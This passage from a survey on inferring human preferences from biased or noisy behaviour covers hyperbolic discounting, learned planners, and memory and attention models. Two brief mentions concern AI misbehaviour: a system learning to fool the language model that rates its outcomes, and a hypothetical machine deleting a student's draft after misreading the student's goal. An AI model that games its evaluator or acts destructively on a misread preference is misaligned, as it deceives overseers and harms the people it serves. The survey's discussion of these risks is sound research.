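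Armstrong's main reservation is that a language model judges descriptions, so it could write well about human flourishing and still apply the words to the wrong things. Others in the discussion expected capable models to learn what such words refer to. One person warned in reply that a separate system rewarded for outcomes the language model rated highly might learn to fool the language model.

In 2024, Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues found that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, overestimated how rational people are. The models predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payoff more often than they do. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so this finding doesn't show how well current models predict human choices.

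Another of their results may matter for longer. When the models inferred what someone wanted from what they had chosen, their answers closely matched those of human judges, who also tend to assume that other people choose rationally. A model that learns to interpret behaviour from human judgements can be expected to make the same assumption, even if it predicts behaviour perfectly. It might correctly predict that most people will take the certain million and then the riskier gamble, but its only basis for calling this a mistake would be that some of the people it learned from called it one.

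A harder test than Armstrong's would be to give a model the hospital data without the blood pressure readings and ask whether the doctors had chosen badly. Armstrong hopes future models will be able to identify what further information is needed to be sure of someone's goal. Here, a good answer would be a question about what the doctors could see that the database didn't record.

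## Modelling and learning human biases

An observer who can tell a person's mistakes from their preferences can build a better model of that person's behaviour. Some researchers write a known bias into the planner by hand, and others learn the planner from examples of behaviour. Each method needs some other premise to replace the assumption of rationality. Nearly all of the tests use simulated people.

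### A planner that gives in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a planner for agents that discount hyperbolically and can have false beliefs. Their examples use a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two identical branches of a doughnut shop. In one, a walker takes the shortest route to the café but stops for a doughnut at the further branch on the way. A perfectly rational person would not do this, whatever they preferred, because they would have either gone to the nearer branch for a doughnut or kept walking to the café.

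Some made-up numbers illustrate how the planner explains the walk. A doughnut is worth 10 units when the walker eats it and −6 one step later. A café meal is worth 4 when eaten and 9 one step later. With k = 1 per step, a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value.

| Plan | Steps to the food | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Café by the short route | 4 | 4/5 + 9/6 = 2.30 |
| Café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shops | 5 | 4/6 + 9/7 = 1.95 |
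| Nearer doughnut shop | 2 | 10/3 − 6/4 = 1.83 |
| Further doughnut shop, on the short route | 3 | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.30 |

A naïve walker takes the short route and expects to walk past the doughnut shop, because from the start the café is worth 2.30 and the doughnut only 1.30. At the shop door, however, the doughnut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café 4/2 + 9/3 = 5, so the walker goes in. A sophisticated walker foresees that the short route would end with the doughnut, worth 1.30 from the start, and so takes the longer route to the café, worth 1.95.

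In Evans and colleagues' model, the expected utility of action a at delay d is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where U is the utility of the step itself and E averages over what may happen next, including the walker's own next action, a′. A naïve walker predicts a′ using the delay d + 1, as if their later self would still see everything from the starting point. A sophisticated walker predicts it using a delay of 0, which is how things will really look when they get there. Both types also choose with some Boltzmann noise.

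### Inferring the bias and the preference together

The observer does not know the walker's type in advance. Each candidate explanation combines a set of utilities, a set of beliefs, a discount rate, a level of noise and a type, which can be naïve, sophisticated or free of discounting. Evans and colleagues start with equal probabilities over a limited range of options for each component and update them by Bayes' rule.

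A single walk can then give evidence about several of these at once. In the example above, suppose the observer knows everything except the type and the café's later benefit, x, and ignores noise. A naïve walker sets out for the café only if x is above 6.2, and gives in at the doughnut shop only if x is below 15. Doing both is evidence that the walker prefers the café, though not by too much. A sophisticated walker takes the long way round only if x is between 8.2 and 15. If x were higher, they could trust themselves to walk past the shop.

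A false belief could also explain why someone takes the longer route, which passes a noodle shop that is closed. The walker may be avoiding doughnuts, or may want noodles and not know the shop is closed. The model keeps both explanations, and gives the noodle explanation more weight if the observer thinks the walker believed the shop was open.

In one example, the observer sees the same person eat twice at the doughnut shop and once at the café, after taking the longer route there. Counting meals would suggest that the person prefers doughnuts. A version of the model without hyperbolic discounting gives the same result, and can account for the trip to the café only as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Eating a doughnut could reflect either liking or temptation, but the detour is hard to explain unless the person wanted to avoid the doughnuts.

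These odds are only about 1.4 to 1, and they depend on the starting probabilities and on which explanations the model includes. They rise if the observer initially considers very noisy choices less likely. Someone who simply likes variety might eat at the same places in the same proportions, but Evans and colleagues' model does not include this possibility.

### Whether people give the same explanations

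Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judgement, because nobody knows the true preferences of an imaginary walker. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area, and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated possible explanations of the puzzling walks from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the walk that ended at the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. Wanting variety, preferring doughnuts and enjoying a long walk all scored lower.

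In the second experiment, people knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge and wrote their own explanations, 31 for one walk and 40 for the other. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, some wrote that the walker hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop. The model ranked these explanations in much the same way, because temptation produces the observed walks only if the utilities fall within a fairly narrow range.

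In the third experiment, which used the three meals, 27 of 50 people (54 per cent) thought the walker preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. But we might also see this split if everyone had guessed.

The first two experiments are evidence that people explain odd behaviour by systematic causes, as the model does, but they don't show that these explanations are correct. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a standard other than human judgement for testing such models.

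### One change for each bias

Chan and colleagues avoided that problem by simulating people whose rewards they had chosen themselves. They also wanted to cover many biases in the same way, so they started from the *Bellman equation*, which describes how a perfect planner values a state:

V(s) = max Σ P(s′|s, a) (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)).

The maximum is over actions and the sum is over next states. A computer can find the values by starting with a guess and applying the equation repeatedly, a method called *value iteration*. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of the equation.

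| Bias | Part changed | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The maximum | Averages over actions, giving better ones more weight |
| Illusion of control | P | Raises each probability to the power n and rescales them |
| Optimism or pessimism | P | Treats good outcomes as more likely than they are, or less |
| Prospect bias | R | Responds less and less to larger rewards, and may weigh losses more than gains |
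| Extremal bias | The sum of R and γV | Cares about the best moment of an experience, not the total |
| Short-sightedness | γ, or the number of repetitions | Discounts heavily or plans only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | γ | Discounts the near future more steeply than the far future |

Ana's café has a free table 80 per cent of the time. With n = 2, she would believe the chance was 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent. With n = 0.1, she would put it at 53 per cent, and would give almost every uncertain event a chance of about 50 per cent.

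The main test used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states each had an unknown reward with four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the person's exact bias, watched up to 30 steps and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of its final probability for the true reward function. Lower is better, and an observer who learned nothing would score ln 64 = 4.16.

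For every bias except prospect bias, at least one strength of the bias led to more accurate inference than perfect rationality did. With each bias at its best setting, the most informative person was an optimist, followed by one with n = 0.1 and a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 10. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so these results don't show that bias usually helps.

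### Why a biased person can reveal more

Behaviour is informative about reward only if people with different rewards behave differently. *Mutual information* measures this:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R|π),

where H(R) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function before seeing the policy and H(R|π) is the average uncertainty left afterwards.

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a person on an icy grid can go around a hole to reach a reward worth 4, or take a closer reward worth either 1 or nothing. A perfect planner goes around the hole in both cases, so the observer learns nothing about the closer reward, and the mutual information between its value and the behaviour is zero. Someone who plans only five steps ahead takes the closer reward if it is worth 1 and otherwise goes for the reward worth 4. If both values are equally likely initially, this behaviour removes all of the observer's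 uncertainty, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

Boltzmann noise helps for the same reason, because how often someone errs shows how strong their preference is. But in practice an observer has to estimate the error rate, which can take a lot of data. With β = 1, a person chooses the better of two options 95 per cent of the time if it is better by 3 units and 98 per cent if it is better by 4. An observer would need roughly 180 choices, on average, to favour a difference of 3 over a difference of 4 by 20 to 1.

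Prospect bias may be the exception, because a person who has it plans perfectly for a distorted version of the reward. There is therefore less reason to expect their behaviour to vary more with the reward than a rational person's does.

A simulated driving test gave similar results. A driver wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Identifying the weight with certainty would have gained the observer ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead gained only 0.004, because such drivers merged in much the same way whatever their weight on speed. A five-step horizon gained 0.56 and a three-step horizon 0.70. These short-sighted drivers were easier to tell apart because the ones who cared most about speed left the road to overtake.

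Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. The driving example shows why they might want to do this only in a simulator. Acting this way is also a form of teaching, so a robot that didn't know people had been trained to do it would misread the demonstration.

### What happens when the observer has the wrong bias

The same variety of behaviour misleads an observer who misunderstands its cause. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who treated every person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The harm to the inference was much larger than any difference between the biases, and the observer could do worse than if it had kept its original probabilities.

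An observer can do worse than learning nothing by becoming confident in a wrong answer. At the start, each of the 64 reward functions has a probability of 1.6 per cent. If misleading evidence lowers the probability of the true one to 0.1 per cent, the log loss rises from 4.16 to 6.9. On the icy grid, for example, the short-sighted person heads for the smaller reward because they haven't noticed the larger one. A Boltzmann observer assumes the person compared the two, and concludes that the smaller reward can't be much less valuable.

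The observer's model could be inexact and still improve inference. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength led to much better inference than the Boltzmann model. Even an observer who assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better than a Boltzmann observer, whether they assumed heavy discounting when the person really planned only a few steps ahead, or limited planning when the person really discounted heavily.

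This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's proof that a slightly wrong discount factor can ruin the inferred reward, probably because Chan and colleagues' observer had only a small set of candidate rewards. It was given the three states that could carry a reward, which excluded the strange alternatives that Skalse and Abate use. The observer also had to be given the kind of bias to look for, and real people have several at once.

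### Learning the planner from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of assuming the wrong bias with the example of a student who misses a deadline. The student starts a paper a month early but underestimates the work, expecting it to take two weeks. An observer that considers only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night for its own sake. A machine acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

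They therefore tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues made some:

- **Assumption 1.** The person plans in the same way in similar environments.
- **Assumption 2a.** The person is close to optimal.
- **Assumption 2b.** The observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

They always combined Assumption 1 with either 2a or 2b. These alternatives resemble Lewis's two rules. Assumption 2a is a weak form of Rationalization, and 2b relies on the kind of knowledge about people's aims that Charity is meant to supply.

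The planner was a neural network designed to imitate value iteration. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Training can adjust either the network's internal settings or the rewards it receives. With known rewards (Assumption 2b), the researchers first adjusted the network until it reproduced the person's behaviour in 7,000 tasks. They then froze it and looked for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in another 1,000 tasks.

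When no rewards were known (Assumption 2a), the network was first trained to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal agents. This rational planner was used to make a first guess at the person's rewards in 8,000 tasks. The planner and the rewards were then adjusted together to fit the person's behaviour better, and at this stage the network could move away from its rational starting point and learn biases.

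Each task was a maze of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried positive or negative rewards. Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of person: optimal, naïve, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident that moves would work, and underconfident. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. To score an inferred reward function, a perfect planner follows it, and the score is the fraction of the maximum reward the planner earns. The table gives the published scores averaged over the six people without noise, the six with noise, and all twelve.

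| Observer | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards, starting from a rational planner | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

### What the rational starting point contributed

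On average, both ways of learning the planner did better than either fixed assumption. But joint learning failed almost completely without the rational starting point. It earned 2.6 per cent, about what a machine would earn by pursuing a randomly chosen reward function, since the rewards in the mazes were roughly balanced between good and bad.

The failed version, which had no rational start, predicted behaviour better than the version with one, even though it had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. Shah and colleagues moved the walls and tested how often each planner and its inferred rewards predicted the person's next move. The version with no rational start was right 71 per cent of the time for the naïve person and 72 per cent for the optimal person, compared with 62 and 64 per cent for the other version. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this.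 The assumption that people are nearly rational distinguished a useful pair of planner and reward from a useless one, which predictive accuracy could not do.

Starting from a rational planner is also a loose way to make this assumption. In an interview with Filan, Shah said it was just the first approach he tried. Filan pointed out that the assumption's strength depends on details such as training time, since a network that trains for longer can move further from its starting point. Shah agreed that a direct penalty for departing from rationality would be easier to control.

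Assumption 1 is also imprecise, because any collection of policies could come from a single planner that treats each maze as a special case. Shah explained that the assumption means one reasonably simple planner covers all the mazes, and that in practice the researchers used one neural network and relied on its tendency to learn simple patterns. The researchers also call this a strong assumption about people, who probably have different biases in different tasks.

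The learned planners did less to correct systematic bias than the overall averages suggest. Five of the six people who acted without noise had such a bias, yet for these six, learning from known rewards scored no better than assuming that they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suspect that seeing where the person ended up was often enough, because the score depended mainly on finding the most valuable square. A bias that changes where someone ends up every time, as a smoker's craving does, would be a harder test.

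Most of the improvement over assuming optimality came from people who chose noisily, and the Boltzmann model handles noise too. Learning helped most clearly with people who both discounted hyperbolically and chose noisily. With known rewards, it scored 98.5 per cent for naïve discounters and 98.8 per cent for sophisticated ones, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 per cent under the Boltzmann assumption.

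### The cost of an approximate planner

The neural network only approximates good planning, which reduced the reward even when there was no bias to learn. When the observed person was optimal and without noise, an observer with an exact planner earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, while one with a learned planner earned about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning was larger than the gain from learning biases, and they recommend combining flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

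The exact planner did not solve the problem by itself, because it assumed nearly optimal choice. It scored under 9 per cent for the noisy optimal and noisy overconfident people, and averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve people.

*Supervised Reward Inference* avoids the loss by leaving out the planner. It trains one network to summarise a person's behaviour and another to predict the reward of any state from that summary, using tasks with known rewards as examples. With enough examples, the method makes the best possible guesses, provided that people behave the same way later as in the examples. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' mazes. On simulated robot tasks, it could learn from very poor demonstrations as long as they still indicated the goal, for instance by failing in a consistent way.

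Both of these methods depend on finding tasks where the observer knows what people want. Filan mentioned one technique from economics, paying people in lottery tickets. According to expected utility theory, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, so the experimenter knows the reward function up to a choice of unit. But people tend to overweight small probabilities, so this technique may assume away one of the biases the experiment is meant to measure.

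Games and paid tasks are easier to arrange, but an observer who learns how people play a game must assume that they make similar mistakes elsewhere. The study that found no correlation between people's consistency in an experiment and in a supermarket is a reason to doubt this. Examples would be hardest to collect for the behaviour that matters most, such as smoking, because nobody can label each smoker with how much they really want to quit.

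### Memory, attention and learning

Since 2025, researchers have added more realistic limits to the planner. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models imperfect memory, and Banerjee and colleagues model the attention of drivers who overlook hazards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still learning what they like. The table shows what each observer infers and what information it needs beforehand.

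| Model | Infers | Takes as known | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: Zhu and colleagues | How fast the person forgets, and what they currently believe | The goal, the environment and the form that forgetting takes | No |
| Attention: Banerjee and colleagues | Habits of noticing or ignoring things | The reward function and a list of possible habits | No |
| Learning: Abdel Sadek and colleagues | The reward function | That the person's choices improve in a particular way, and in one version β | No |

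The memory and attention models infer the planner given a known reward, and the learning model infers the reward given a description of the planner. Evans and colleagues inferred both, but none of these models does.

In the memory model, a simulated person looks at an object in a side room, then has to walk to the end of a corridor where there is a matching object. At each step, every stored sighting of the object has some chance of being lost. The person doesn't know what they have lost, but plans well with what remains. With perfect memory, they look once and go straight to the goal. With a 40 per cent chance of losing each sighting, they learn to look several times before leaving, and with a 70 per cent chance they sometimes turn back to check. With no memory, they guess without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude from the second visit that the person likes the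 room.

Zhu and colleagues' observer tracks many guesses about the forgetting rate and, for each, many guesses about what the person remembers. It gives more weight to the guesses that best explain each new action. Its average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps. Forgetting rates of 40 and 60 per cent were hard to tell apart for a while, because they often lead to the same actions.

They also trained an assistant that used these estimates. It mostly left people with good memories alone, gave reminders to moderately forgetful people, and told those with very poor memories which way to go. Giving this kind of help requires explaining the person's behaviour correctly, because a reminder helps someone who has forgotten the goal but not someone who has changed their mind about it.

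Banerjee and colleagues tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could reproduce the behaviour of a simulated driver who overlooks ice. They gave it the driver's real rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting cones and cars, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount factor. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted model crossed only one of them, behaved more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A reward function with a separate number for every move could have fitted better, but it would not have explained the driver's behaviour.

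They then used a more realistic simulator with street scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The method recovered three habits of attending to other vehicles based on how those vehicles were moving, using about 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers. The other cars followed the paths of real drivers, but the drivers under study were programs, so Banerjee and colleagues name tests on human behaviour as an important next step. They also assume that drivers decide what to pay attention to once, at the start, so the model would not fit a driver who suddenly notices a child near the road.

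Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proofs show that what an observer can infer about a person's preferences depends heavily on what the observer assumes about learning. Someone who picks a thriller every night from the first day has no regret if thrillers are their favourite, but also none if they like every kind of film equally. An observer cannot tell which is true, however long they watch.

If the person's choices instead approach Boltzmann rationality, their frequencies separate the two. For a viewer who picks thrillers 70 per cent of the time, comedies 20 and westerns 10, setting β = 1 makes the reward for thrillers ln(70/20) = 1.25 higher than for comedies, and the reward for comedies ln(20/10) = 0.69 higher than for westerns. Early exploratory choices distort these figures, but less so as the record grows. The estimates are least reliable for films the viewer rarely picks.

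Both versions assume that the person's mistakes eventually disappear or turn into noise. This is plausible for someone choosing films, but a long-term smoker who wants to quit may have stopped improving years ago. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that even the Boltzmann version leaves out limits on human thinking, because it requires the person to end up with exact estimates of every reward.

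### More than one rationality parameter

A less ambitious approach keeps the Boltzmann model but lets β vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for chatbots that learn from people's comparisons of answers. It sets β for each comparison according to how reliable that comparison is likely to be, so that those prone to bias count for less.

Lowering β for unreliable judgements helps if enough reliable comparisons point the other way. But as with the smoker, a lower β only delays the wrong conclusion, so if people nearly always prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model will still learn to favour confidence. The method also requires someone to decide which judgements are unreliable.

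Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature of a task its own β. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They keep the cup upright and avoid collisions, but pass a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In the model, the probability of a movement τ is proportional to

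exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) measures feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If the person paid no attention to the laptop, βᵢ is zero and every value of θᵢ fits the demonstration equally well. Indifference looks exactly the same, so the robot asks.

It first finds the features that varied a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It judges this by comparing the variation with that of simulated robots, some of which took the feature into account and some of which didn't. A language model helps to rule out features that are unlikely to matter to anyone. The robot then tells the person which features it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with those in mind. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it accounts for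 which features the person was attending to in each.

Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm. People gave more informative demonstrations when the robot explained what it was unsure about than when they had no guidance or only watched what the robot had learned. This is one of the few models that infer what someone wants despite a particular weakness and have been tested with people. Another is Kim and colleagues' model of variable planning depth, which they fitted to players of two games.

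The method still assumes that people show what they want once they are paying attention. A question about the laptop might also make someone keep further away from it than they otherwise would, because they suppose the robot had a reason to ask. But a question can distinguish two explanations that no number of ordinary demonstrations could tell apart, and it doesn't require a complete theory of human error.

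Shah has moved in a similar direction. He told Filan he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He would expect an AI system asked to design a city to read about urban planning, survey future residents and check its plans with the person who asked. He thought watching people and inferring their goals would make up much less than a fifth of what such a system did.
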